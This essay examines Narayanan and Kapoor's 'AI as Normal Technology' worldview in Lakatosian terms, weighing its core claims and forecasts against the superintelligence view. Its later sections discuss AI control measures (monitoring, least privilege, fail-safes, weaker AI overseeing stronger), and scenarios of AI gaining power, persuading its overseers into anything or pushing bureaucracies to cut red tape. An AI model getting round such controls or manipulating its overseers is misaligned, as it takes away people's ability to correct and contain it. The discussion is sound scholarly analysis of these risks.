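# "AI as Normal Technology": which claims are held fixed and which forecasts could be refuted

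## What is the "AI as normal technology" view, and what are a hard core and a protective belt?

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that will spread slowly through society and that people and institutions can control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on April 14, 2025. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they think that controlling AI requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough.

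The essay became one of the most widely discussed accounts of where AI is heading. Some of its claims are forecasts that events could contradict in a year or two. Others are assumptions about how any technology comes to change a society, and a person could keep holding them even after several forecasts failed. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos had names for this division. The *hard core* of a research programme is the set of claims that its researchers refuse to give up, and the *protective belt* is the set of auxiliary assumptions that they change instead.

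### What "normal" means

"AI as Normal Technology" counts technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet, as normal. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, largely to correct misreadings of the word "normal". They did not mean that AI's effects would be mundane or predictable. Nobody could have predicted the consequences of cars and social media from the technology itself, and chatbots have already had unexpected effects too. The spread of AI companions and of "AI psychosis" (mental harm linked to flattering chatbots) surprised most observers. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have shown that they oppose treating AI as an exception to history.

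The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, liked the label as a tactic because it puts the burden of proof on people who expect the coming decades of AI to be unlike anything before. The tactic works only if AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor attach three meanings to the sentence "AI is normal technology". It describes present AI, which they regard as a tool rather than a humanlike mind. It predicts that, in the foreseeable future, AI will spread gradually and people will still direct it. It also prescribes how people should treat AI, with resilience, a society's capacity to limit and recover from harm, as the main defence against catastrophe. Anyone can check the description against current systems, while testing the prediction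 takes time. No observation can refute a prescription by itself, though a failed prediction may remove the grounds for it. The prediction and the prescription also depend on each other, because Narayanan and Kapoor think human choices could still produce radically different futures, including ones they consider unlikely. If firms and governments dropped their safeguards and disaster followed, a defender could reply that the prediction had assumed people would follow the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome, give no probabilities, leave out military AI, and decline to guess what comes after the world of advanced AI that they sketch.

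The rival position, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the superintelligence view, is that AI may soon far exceed human abilities and then escape human control or transform the world abruptly. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues released two weeks before the essay, in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they dispute the step from what a system can do to how much power it has over its surroundings. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they work on alignment, which means making the system's aims match human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the system's power. The two views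 differ so much that each side has trouble even asking the other questions. When the *AI 2027* group asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. When pressed to describe 2035 or 2045, they declined because they think such scenarios are only meaningful within the other worldview.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow effects depends on distinguishing four processes that people lump together as "AI progress". *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that let AI do more. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one of those products. *Diffusion* is the broader social process through which adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, diffusion can require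 new kinds of organization, new norms and new laws.

Ohm gives an example from law. A company creates the next version of a large language model (invention), and somebody builds an improved legal research tool on it (innovation). An individual law firm decides to use the tool (adoption), and law firms take it up in large numbers (diffusion).

The example also helps explain why success at the first stage need not carry over to the last. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as evidence about methods but learned very little from it about legal practice, because the exam tests knowledge of the subject, while a task like preparing a court filing requires judgement and has no single correct answer. A useful product has to handle that kind of work, and the firm that buys it has to find out which answers its lawyers must check. Before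 the tool changes the profession, firms might also have to rethink how they bill clients and train junior staff, and courts might have to decide who is responsible for a citation that the software made up. Narayanan and Kapoor call such factors outside the AI system speed limits, and they see some at every stage.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main precedent. It cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos were widespread but had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they organized work and hired and trained workers.

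The September 2025 guide separates diffusion from *deployment*, which means making a capability available to users. A software company can deploy a new model to every subscribing law firm overnight, but measuring diffusion requires knowing how many of the lawyers use it, for how long and on what. The number of people who have tried a tool can therefore rise quickly while the intensity of use, the share of their time or work that involves AI, stays low. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that deployment used to be gradual, and that its near-instant speed has removed one bottleneck and probably made diffusion slightly faster.

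If the later stages set the pace, a breakthrough in methods is not evidence against a forecast of slow effects. When interest in their essay rose in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor told the new sympathizers that they had possibly misunderstood the thesis, which never depended on capabilities stalling. They wrote that a breakthrough announced the next day should likewise make nobody more sceptical of it. This is consistent, but it rules out most headline AI news as evidence, and a reader may fairly wonder what would count against the view.

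### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos dealt with the same worry about physics in his 1970 paper "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He was responding to Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it.

The difficulty with Popper's test begins in logic. Newton's laws do not by themselves tell an astronomer what the night sky will look like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, the astronomer also needs auxiliary hypotheses about the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies involved. Write H for the theory, A for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for the observation that they jointly predict:

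1. If H and A are both true, then O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

The conclusion leaves open whether H or A is at fault, so scientists have to choose which to blame. For Lakatos, a research programme is a series of theories whose defenders agree in advance never to blame H, the hard core. When a prediction fails, they adjust or replace something in A, the protective belt. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the *negative heuristic*.

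The *positive heuristic* is a looser set of hints about how to develop the belt. In Lakatos's account, Newton started with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. He then had both bodies orbit their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave the bodies size, and later included the planets' pull on one another. Newton must have known that the early versions were false. He also knew roughly what would replace them, and conflicts with observation had little effect on the order of his changes.

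A determined person could protect any belief this way, so Lakatos judged a programme by how its theories change. A programme produces a series of theories, each modifying the last to deal with some anomaly. The series is *theoretically progressive* if every new version predicts a novel fact, meaning one that was improbable or even impossible given earlier knowledge. It is *empirically progressive* if observation confirms some of those predictions. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. A programme can degenerate because its defenders modify it only to accommodate what has already happened, or because they keep predicting new things that never happen.

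Lakatos wanted every revision to predict something new, but it was enough if a prediction came true "every now and then". In the meantime, scientists could reasonably tolerate a long run of apparent refutations. He also thought that observations could not overthrow a theory until there was a better one. A new theory replaces an old one when it explains everything the old one got right and makes further predictions, some of which prove correct. If a programme stops predicting new facts, its defenders might have to abandon even its hard core.

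### Uranus and Mercury

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile a known planet's orbit with Newton's laws, which worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, describe the episode in Lakatos's terms, with Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation as the hard core and the number of planets as part of the protective belt.

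Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Alexis Bouvard, who tabulated the observations in 1821, suspected that an unknown outer planet was disturbing it. In the same decade Friedrich Bessel considered a more radical explanation, that gravity departed from Newton's inverse-square law. That would have meant changing the core, but experiments counted against the idea and astronomers had dropped it by the 1840s. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working independently, kept Newton's laws and calculated where an extra planet would have to be. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune using Le Verrier's figures. Adding a planet had reconciled Newton's theory with the orbit of Uranus and had also led to a new prediction that astronomers could check.

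The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun shifts by a measured 5600 arcseconds per century, according to *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011), whereas Newtonian mechanics predicts 5557. The difference, 43 arcseconds, is about a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier pointed out the discrepancy in 1859 and again proposed a planet, this time between Mercury and the sun, which he named Vulcan. An amateur astronomer reported seeing it cross the sun's face. Le Verrier worked out an orbit and announced dates for future crossings, and when Vulcan failed to appear he changed the orbit and tried again. Astronomers kept looking during solar eclipses until 1908. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, a new account of gravity, explained the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet, so the fault had been in the Newtonian core.

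In 1859 nobody could have told from their form that Neptune was a good repair to Newton's theory and Vulcan a bad one. Vulcan met Lakatos's first condition, because it predicted something new, but it failed the second. After that, astronomers adjusted its predicted orbit only to explain why they hadn't found it. More than half a century passed before a better theory resolved the problem, and Lakatos thought astronomers had been right to stay with Newton in the meantime. A view about changes that take decades has some claim to the same patience, but a forecast's survival is weaker evidence when little could have refuted it in the short run.

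### Treating a worldview as a research programme

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their essay had the unusual goal of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". By a worldview they mean a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and perhaps values that reinforce one another. Lakatos's scheme suits such a bundle better than Popper's test, because one failed prediction leaves most of the bundle intact. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that well-established patterns of diffusion will hold for AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise, which is how people treat a hard core. Their predictions, which were meant to show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, serve as the protective belt. In the guide they also describe a core, a causal framework that they distinguish from any particular effect of AI.

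Lakatos's account fits less well with the guide's remark that if the view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. In his account, research programmes are constantly slightly wrong, and they survive because their defenders revise the protective belt and keep the hard core.

Any detailed sorting of their claims is therefore a reconstruction, and one could dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use Lakatos's terms, and apart from that remark about a causal framework, they did not say which claims they would keep and which they would give up. Lakatos called his own case studies "rational reconstructions" and wanted historians to check them against what people had actually done. His account of the chemist William Prout shows why such checks are needed. Lakatos presented Prout as knowing that many measurements contradicted his theory of atomic weights, then admitted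 in a footnote that the real Prout had denied there were any such anomalies.

The parallel with astronomy is inexact, partly because the normal technology view includes advice and Newton's laws do not. Lakatos cites a warning from the philosopher John Watkins that a person may reject a doctrine as a statement of fact and still follow it as a rule. Somebody could likewise stop believing that AI spreads slowly and still think that governments should treat it like electricity. Firms and officials might also act on what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and so help make the forecasts come true, whereas planets don't respond to forecasts. Lakatos also observed that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error, and Narayanan and Kapoor called the 2025 essay an initial articulation of their views and planned a book-length version for 2027. Until they specify which claims are in the hard core, the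 best way to classify a claim is to look at whether they argue from it or offer it as a prediction, and whether they abandon it when the evidence turns against it.

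## Which claims do the authors hold fixed?

Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to naming a hard core in the guide they published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. They wrote that the core of their thesis is a causal framework for understanding how AI relates to society, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have", and that anyone who shares this causal understanding already accepts the thesis. A reader could therefore accept this core and still think that their forecasts about jobs or elections are badly wrong.

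In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) again described the view as a causal model of how AI capabilities affect the economy and society, and said it was "not a slogan".

### Five core claims

Neither of them has written the framework out as a list, but the essay and the guide support five claims:

1. A long causal chain runs from an increase in AI capability to an effect on society.
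2. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and not when a laboratory develops it.
3. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.
4. Past general-purpose technologies are the default guide to what AI will do, unless specific evidence shows that AI is different.
5. Technology does not determine its own effects, because people and institutions help to shape them.

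Even with many steps between a new model and a reorganized industry, the world would change abruptly if each step took only a week. Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction of slow change on their claims about outside limits and past technologies. In the keynote, Narayanan used the example of medicine, where the hard part of developing a treatment is often a clinical trial that needs thousands of people and takes 10 to 15 years. Better models might lead to better drugs, but researchers would still need trials to find out whether patients survive them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improved by learning from practice, but AlphaZero needed a few hours while the cars needed more than two decades, because developers could not safely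 put many more of them on real roads at each round.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects on society. This explains why they are more willing to discuss how change will unfold than what it will lead to. Their example in the guide is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* group, about what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects did not even get the direction right, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence for a general claim about technology, but it does show that someone can predict a technology accurately and still misjudge how people will use it.

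### The test for membership

A claim belongs in the core if Narayanan and Kapoor protect it, either by saying in advance that it would survive a certain kind of evidence or by reinterpreting evidence that seems to contradict it.

They word their first two claims so that faster research alone could not count against them. In the essay they write that their argument for slow effects applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think both benefits and risks arise in deployment. They also protect the claim about outside limits, writing in the guide that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual patterns. By the 2026 keynote he was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity of that kind occurs, so the protection is now conditional.

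Narayanan and Kapoor have attached a condition to their reliance on past technologies from the start, and the assumption that AI resembles them is the least secure of the claims they hold fixed. When people pointed to how quickly ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that two months was too short for the hard parts of diffusion to begin. "AI as Normal Technology" also says that their disagreement about whether adoption is rapid reinforces their assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies. The assumption thus affects how they read the evidence that could overturn it. Their reading may still be right, but they treat the assumption as more than a forecast.

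Narayanan and Kapoor often introduce claims outside the core with "we predict", as when they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. They also retract such claims. They had attributed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, the tendency to think that whatever change one is living through must be the biggest. In the guide, they wrote that they had been wrong. They now think instant deployment forces people to keep deciding whether to use each new capability, which makes adoption feel faster than it is. They kept their causal framework when they changed this explanation.

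### GPT-5 and the breakthrough that should not matter

The authors say that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind. This remark illustrates the test, because it protects their core claims from evidence in both directions. They deserve credit for ruling out both kinds of evidence, since someone who only wanted to protect a favourite theory would have welcomed the people who adopted it after GPT-5.

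The same passage of the guide does, however, present GPT-5 as a good example of AI companies shifting their effort from models to products. ChatGPT users had mostly ignored the slower "thinking" models for nearly a year. GPT-5 came with an automatic switch that chose a model for them, which greatly increased the use of thinking models. On this reading, GPT-5 was a success and suggested that companies were starting to accept that they had to build products and help customers adopt them. OpenAI was already sending engineers to work with the farm-equipment maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on things such as personalized advice about pesticides.

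The two remarks are consistent, since one concerns capabilities and the other concerns products. But together they can accommodate very different releases. If a weak model with a better interface illustrates the framework and a much stronger model is irrelevant to it, it is fair to ask which release could have counted against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this later in the guide, when they describe plans for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents. They wanted to turn it into an early warning system that detects when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for transformative effects in a given field. They regard such thresholds as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, and they say that reaching one would test their theses about non-technological barriers much more severely. A breakthrough therefore becomes evidence for or against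 those theses only some time after it is announced. If agents became able to do most of an occupation's work and employers reorganized that occupation within a year, the barriers would have been much weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think, whereas ten years of little change would strongly support their view.

### Fact and prescription

In the guide, the third claim is that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". This combines a factual claim with a recommendation, which is in brackets. One could check the factual claim by listing what now stops AI systems from doing more, such as drug regulation, liability law and passwords the systems don't have. Narayanan and Kapoor often combine the two kinds of claim. In the essay, they call AI a tool that people "can and should" keep under control, and write that societies probably "will not (and should not)" let developers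 rapidly scale up experiments.

But people partly make the fact true by following the recommendation. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a market disruption in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, new rules introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when it crosses a set threshold. Trading programs now face an outside limit because people chose to impose one. Social media went less well, according to the essay. Companies competed to make their feeds depend more on recommendation algorithms, market forces did not align their revenue with the public's interest, and regulators were slow to act.

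No observation can refute the recommendation, but it can still fail as advice. People may ignore it, try and fail to follow it, or follow it and find that it doesn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor judge their opponents' advice in the same way. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, because they think governments could not enforce it and because it would create single points of failure.

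The same test applies to resilience, and the early evidence is mixed at best. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments had so far been reluctant to invest in it. They also thought that sclerosis in the US federal government was making drastic restrictions on AI companies look attractive by comparison. Both authors want governments to build many of the outside limits, but by their account governments had not been doing so.

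A failure can count against different claims, depending on whether limits were in place. Suppose an AI system does serious damage at a power company. If the company had restricted the system's access and the system got around the restriction, the damage is evidence against the factual claim that outside limits can hold. If the company had removed the restriction to save money, the damage is instead evidence against the expectation that firms will maintain such limits. Defenders and critics will both be tempted afterward to choose the description that suits them, so it helps to record beforehand which limits are in place.

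### One core or two?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely different, and that a person can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that improvements in capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it isn't particularly hard.

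The journalist Derek Thompson took up that offer. He described the essay as among the best and wisest writing he had seen about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. By Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he accepts that AI will affect the labour market slowly. Growth had been average, US unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. He disagrees with them about the risks. AI can develop dangerous capabilities that its developers did not expect, and Thompson thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release.

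In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their labour-market argument depends on how slowly organizations change. Their argument about misuse depends instead on how much resilience a society builds and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They conceded that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption.

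That concession narrows the first core claim. A hospital has to reorganize a lot before a new diagnostic model benefits any patient, but a criminal who wants to use the same model to write fraudulent emails may have almost nothing to reorganize. The claim about a long causal chain therefore applies to productive use and offers little reassurance about misuse. For misuse, the argument has to rest mostly on the claim about outside limits, such as email filters, well-maintained software and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

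Even so, one core with two protective belts seems a better description than two cores. Both arguments need the claim that a system cannot remove outside limits by becoming more capable. They also share the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this premise almost in passing in the guide, and they support it by separating capability from power. The speed of organizational change belongs to the economic belt, and the offence-defence balance belongs to the safety belt. If AI turned out to help attackers more than defenders, the safety argument would be seriously weakened but the economic one could remain unchanged, which is roughly Thompson's position.

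This also helps make sense of the guide's puzzling remark that the view is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the normal technology view and *AI 2027* are both coherent accounts of how technology affects society, and that mixing pieces of the two risks inconsistency. This seems to conflict with letting readers accept the economic claims without the safety claims.

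The two statements are consistent if they concern different kinds of error. An error about the offence-defence balance would affect only one part of the view, while an error about outside limits would affect all of it. If a system could get past regulators, win over institutions and redesign its surroundings simply by becoming capable enough, the barriers to economic change would fall, and so would the controls that are supposed to make alignment unnecessary. The history of electricity would no longer be much of a guide, and the speed of progress in laboratories would matter a great deal. It is fair to call that error "wholesale", but the authors have no good reason to call it the most likely one, because a view with this many separate forecasts could be wrong in many small ways.

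### Is the thesis empty?

Many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", according to the guide, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to mind, since they call it a very weak claim themselves. They say that readers who expect more from the word "normal" look for a test that separates normal technologies from abnormal ones, and that no such test exists. They claim only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. The title omits "a" before "normal technology", which signals that they mean everything people call AI, as well as similar technologies that go by other names.

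Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the objection that a thesis that is true whatever happens teaches us little. They reply that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, and that theirs is worth stating because the superintelligence view denies it. A critic, the blogger theahura (2026), later illustrated this in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that if AI can do everything a human can do, but better, it is almost tautological that no jobs will be left for humans, and that if it can't, it is almost tautological that some will. Narayanan and Kapoor would not grant the first claim, because they argue in the essay that people would move to tasks not yet automated, including new ones, so automating every present task would not make human labour superfluous.

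*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as "paradigmatic" and argues against six of their theses, including slow diffusion, strict speed limits on progress, and control without alignment. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. A laboratory with superintelligence could then use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This contradicts the claim that external limits on AI will remain beyond its control.

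The two sides even disagree about which limits lie outside the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow development of self-driving cars to the need for safety on public roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and suspects that AI takes longer because it learns less from each example. That would be a limit inside the system, and a better design could remove it. Both explanations are probably partly true. A system that learned as quickly as a teenager would need fewer risky miles, so safety would delay its developers less, but a regulator might still want many miles of evidence before licensing a fleet.

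The claim about outside limits is not a tautology, but the claim about deployment is closer to one. If "deployment" covers every use of a model, including by the researchers who built it, benefits and harms could hardly arise any other way. If it means release to outside users, the claim is substantive, and the AI Futures Project rejects it. In its scenario, AI laboratories are among the most important adopters. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and already work with their own latest models, so a great deal could happen there before the public had anything to adopt.

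Narayanan and Kapoor's reply therefore works better for some parts of the core than for others. It is also hard to reconcile with their description of the thesis as very weak. The claim that some chain of events separates a capability from its effects, and that people can influence those events, is weak, and the AI Futures Project could accept it. But Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people need not worry so much about the speed of capability development, which requires the strong claim that the outside limits will hold however capable AI becomes.

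Evidence may not be able to settle a claim even when somebody denies it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the essay that some of the differences between the camps are unlikely to be resolved empirically. That would not have troubled Lakatos, who judged a research programme by its predictions and did not require its hard core to be testable by itself.

### The four theses of November 2026

On November 10, 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their worldview with Rishi Bommasani, when the three announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, gave four theses:

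- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
- Institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs a broad portfolio of defences against AI risks, in which alignment is only one part and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

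The second thesis keeps the long causal chain and the outside limits, but its tone changes slightly, because "more than" leaves room for capabilities to affect the pace as well. The target is still technological determinism. Kapoor and colleagues draw a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's transformative potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. Determinists are high on the first axis and low on the second. They include AI company chiefs who expect a century of progress within a few years, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want above all to slow capabilities down. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and think technology must conform to them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner where people take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. The normal technology view therefore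 has two main rivals here, up from one in 2025.

The four theses don't directly state two of the five core claims: that benefits and risks arise at deployment, and that past technologies are the default guide. The term "general-purpose technology" hints at the second. The theses also omit the word "normal". These omissions are weak evidence of a change of mind, because three people wrote the theses to launch an organization and linked to the 2025 essay when they mentioned bottlenecks.

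Prescriptions also make up a larger share of the worldview than they did in 2025. The third and fourth theses are mostly about what people should reform or build. In 2025 the advice on resilience followed from the causal framework, but in the guide it is part of what defines the worldview. Someone could accept the whole causal framework and still reject the fourth thesis, for example because they think resilience is too expensive. By the guide's definition, that person would still subscribe to the normal technology thesis.

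### Watters's objection

Most critics think AI is too extraordinary to be called normal. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects instead that the label places AI in a familiar story in which science and technology move inevitably in one direction, called "progress". She made this argument in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk for a California State University series on November 23, 2026. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor were pushing back against people who expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity. But she thinks that in both stories the public is expected to surrender to something inevitable, and she wants people to examine technology in terms of political power, meaning who gets to decide.

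Watters draws on *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble's study of industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that corporate and military interests shaped computer-based automation, and that engineers who present themselves as neutral agents of progress protect their work from political scrutiny. If he was right, the history of automation shows what people in power at the time chose rather than how technologies naturally spread.

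Part of Watters's criticism misreads the essay. She takes "normal" to mean mundane, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny, and they reject inevitability as firmly as she does. In the essay, they also warn about inequality, concentrated power and companies that use AI for extractive ends. Watters acknowledges that her reading may be ungenerous and that she may not know their later views.

The rest of the objection does challenge a core claim, that past technologies are the default guide. Electricity and the internet were widely adopted, so a person who starts from them will tend to ask how fast AI will spread and what is slowing it down, and to treat whether people should want it in a given school or office as secondary. Words like "barrier" and "bottleneck" have the same bias, because they describe things to be removed. Kapoor and colleagues wrote two weeks before the talk that preserving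 the status quo as a goal in itself stands in the way of "technology-enabled societal progress", and their examples were resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. They may be right about both. But a teacher who refuses to use AI in class has also made a decision about how society will use a technology, and anyone who believes that people shape technology's effects has to count her refusal as one of the possible outcomes.

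## Does more capable AI mean more powerful AI, and can institutions keep control?

In the middle parts of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that outside limits will hold however capable AI becomes. They start by dropping the word "intelligence".

### From capability to power to harm

"AI as Normal Technology" objects to the word "intelligence" on two grounds. First, nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone to measure them on a single scale, so the popular picture of animals, people and future AI along one line has no clear meaning. Second, humans' power in the world comes from their knowledge and tools rather than their intelligence. Our distant ancestors had much the same brains and bodies as people today but could not alter the planet's climate, as we can.

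Narayanan and Kapoor therefore use two other words. *Capability* is what a system can do when somebody asks or permits it to, and *power* is its ability to change its environment. A model that can write payment software has a capability, but it has power over a bank's money only if it holds the bank's credentials. With the two words separated, their argument about catastrophe goes like this:

1. AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.
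2. A very capable system causes a catastrophe only if it gains a great deal of power and that power then works against human interests.
3. People can intervene at either step. They can stop capability from turning into power, or they can make sure that a powerful system acts as they intend.
4. People already know many ways to limit a system's power, whereas attempts to train models to refuse harmful requests have proved brittle.
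5. Most of the effort should therefore go into limiting power.

People who hold the superintelligence view can accept the first three steps but reject the fourth, so they focus on alignment.

But gaining power is itself something a system can be good at. A model skilled at finding flaws in software may be able to get into the bank's systems without being given credentials. The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it doesn't show that AI will become more capable without also becoming more powerful.

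### Is superintelligence incoherent?

The same change of vocabulary explains why Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Humans have always extended their abilities with tools, so the fair comparison is between a future system and people who can use such systems.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes an exception for tasks that depend on speed. In chess, a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. The paper claims that few important tasks are like this. When one is, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

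The AI Futures Project replies by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses arguments of this kind to conclude that no machine can be larger than a human. But a jumbo jet is larger than a human, even though size has no single scale either. A snake might be 40 feet long and 6 inches wide, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about both.

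This answers the complaint about measurement well, because a quantity without an exact scale can still have clear cases. It is less effective against the comparison with people assisted by AI. The problem with that comparison is that it is partly true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also improves the person who uses it. But that doesn't settle who is in charge. A grandmaster who accepts the machine's every move belongs to a team as strong as the machine but controls very little of the game. Control depends on how many tasks turn out like chess. Persuasion matters especially, because a system that could talk its overseers into anything could get around most other limits.

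### Control without relying on alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which they describe as delegating safety decisions entirely to the AI while it runs. The other is having a person approve every action. Constant approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor.

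"AI as Normal Technology" draws most of its alternative methods of control from engineering and computer security. Auditors can check how well a system meets its stated goals, before release and at intervals afterwards. Operators can monitor it as it runs and step in when it behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and AI systems can have circuit breakers like those in financial markets. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make important actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the work of controlling AI to make up a growing share of human jobs, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

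None of these methods requires a system to have good aims. Some forms of alignment may work against them. A model would be better at judging whether a request is malicious if it could read the user's emails and search history, but that access breaks the rule of least privilege and gives the model more power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers who entrust safety decisions to AI can increase the risk they are trying to reduce.

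Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies will pay for controls mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, and that the threat of losing a licence kept companies careful.

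"AI as Normal Technology" also acknowledges that clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators competed by cutting safety, because workers and customers bore the cost of the resulting harm. This ended when regulators made the companies bear that cost. The prediction about markets therefore applies only where people can trace a harm to a company and make that company pay.

### Early tests and "speculative" risk

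Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, although nobody meant any harm. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most *speculative* risk they discuss. By their definition, a risk is speculative if people don't know whether it is really zero and more observation or research could tell them. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They consider the risk of nuclear war different because it depends on events that nobody can foresee, so more measurement won't remove the uncertainty.

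In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes the order literally and seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this risk is real, because a system has to perform reliably in minor roles before an organization gives it a major one. They ask readers to imagine a robot whose owner sends it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, and would not give it control of anything important.

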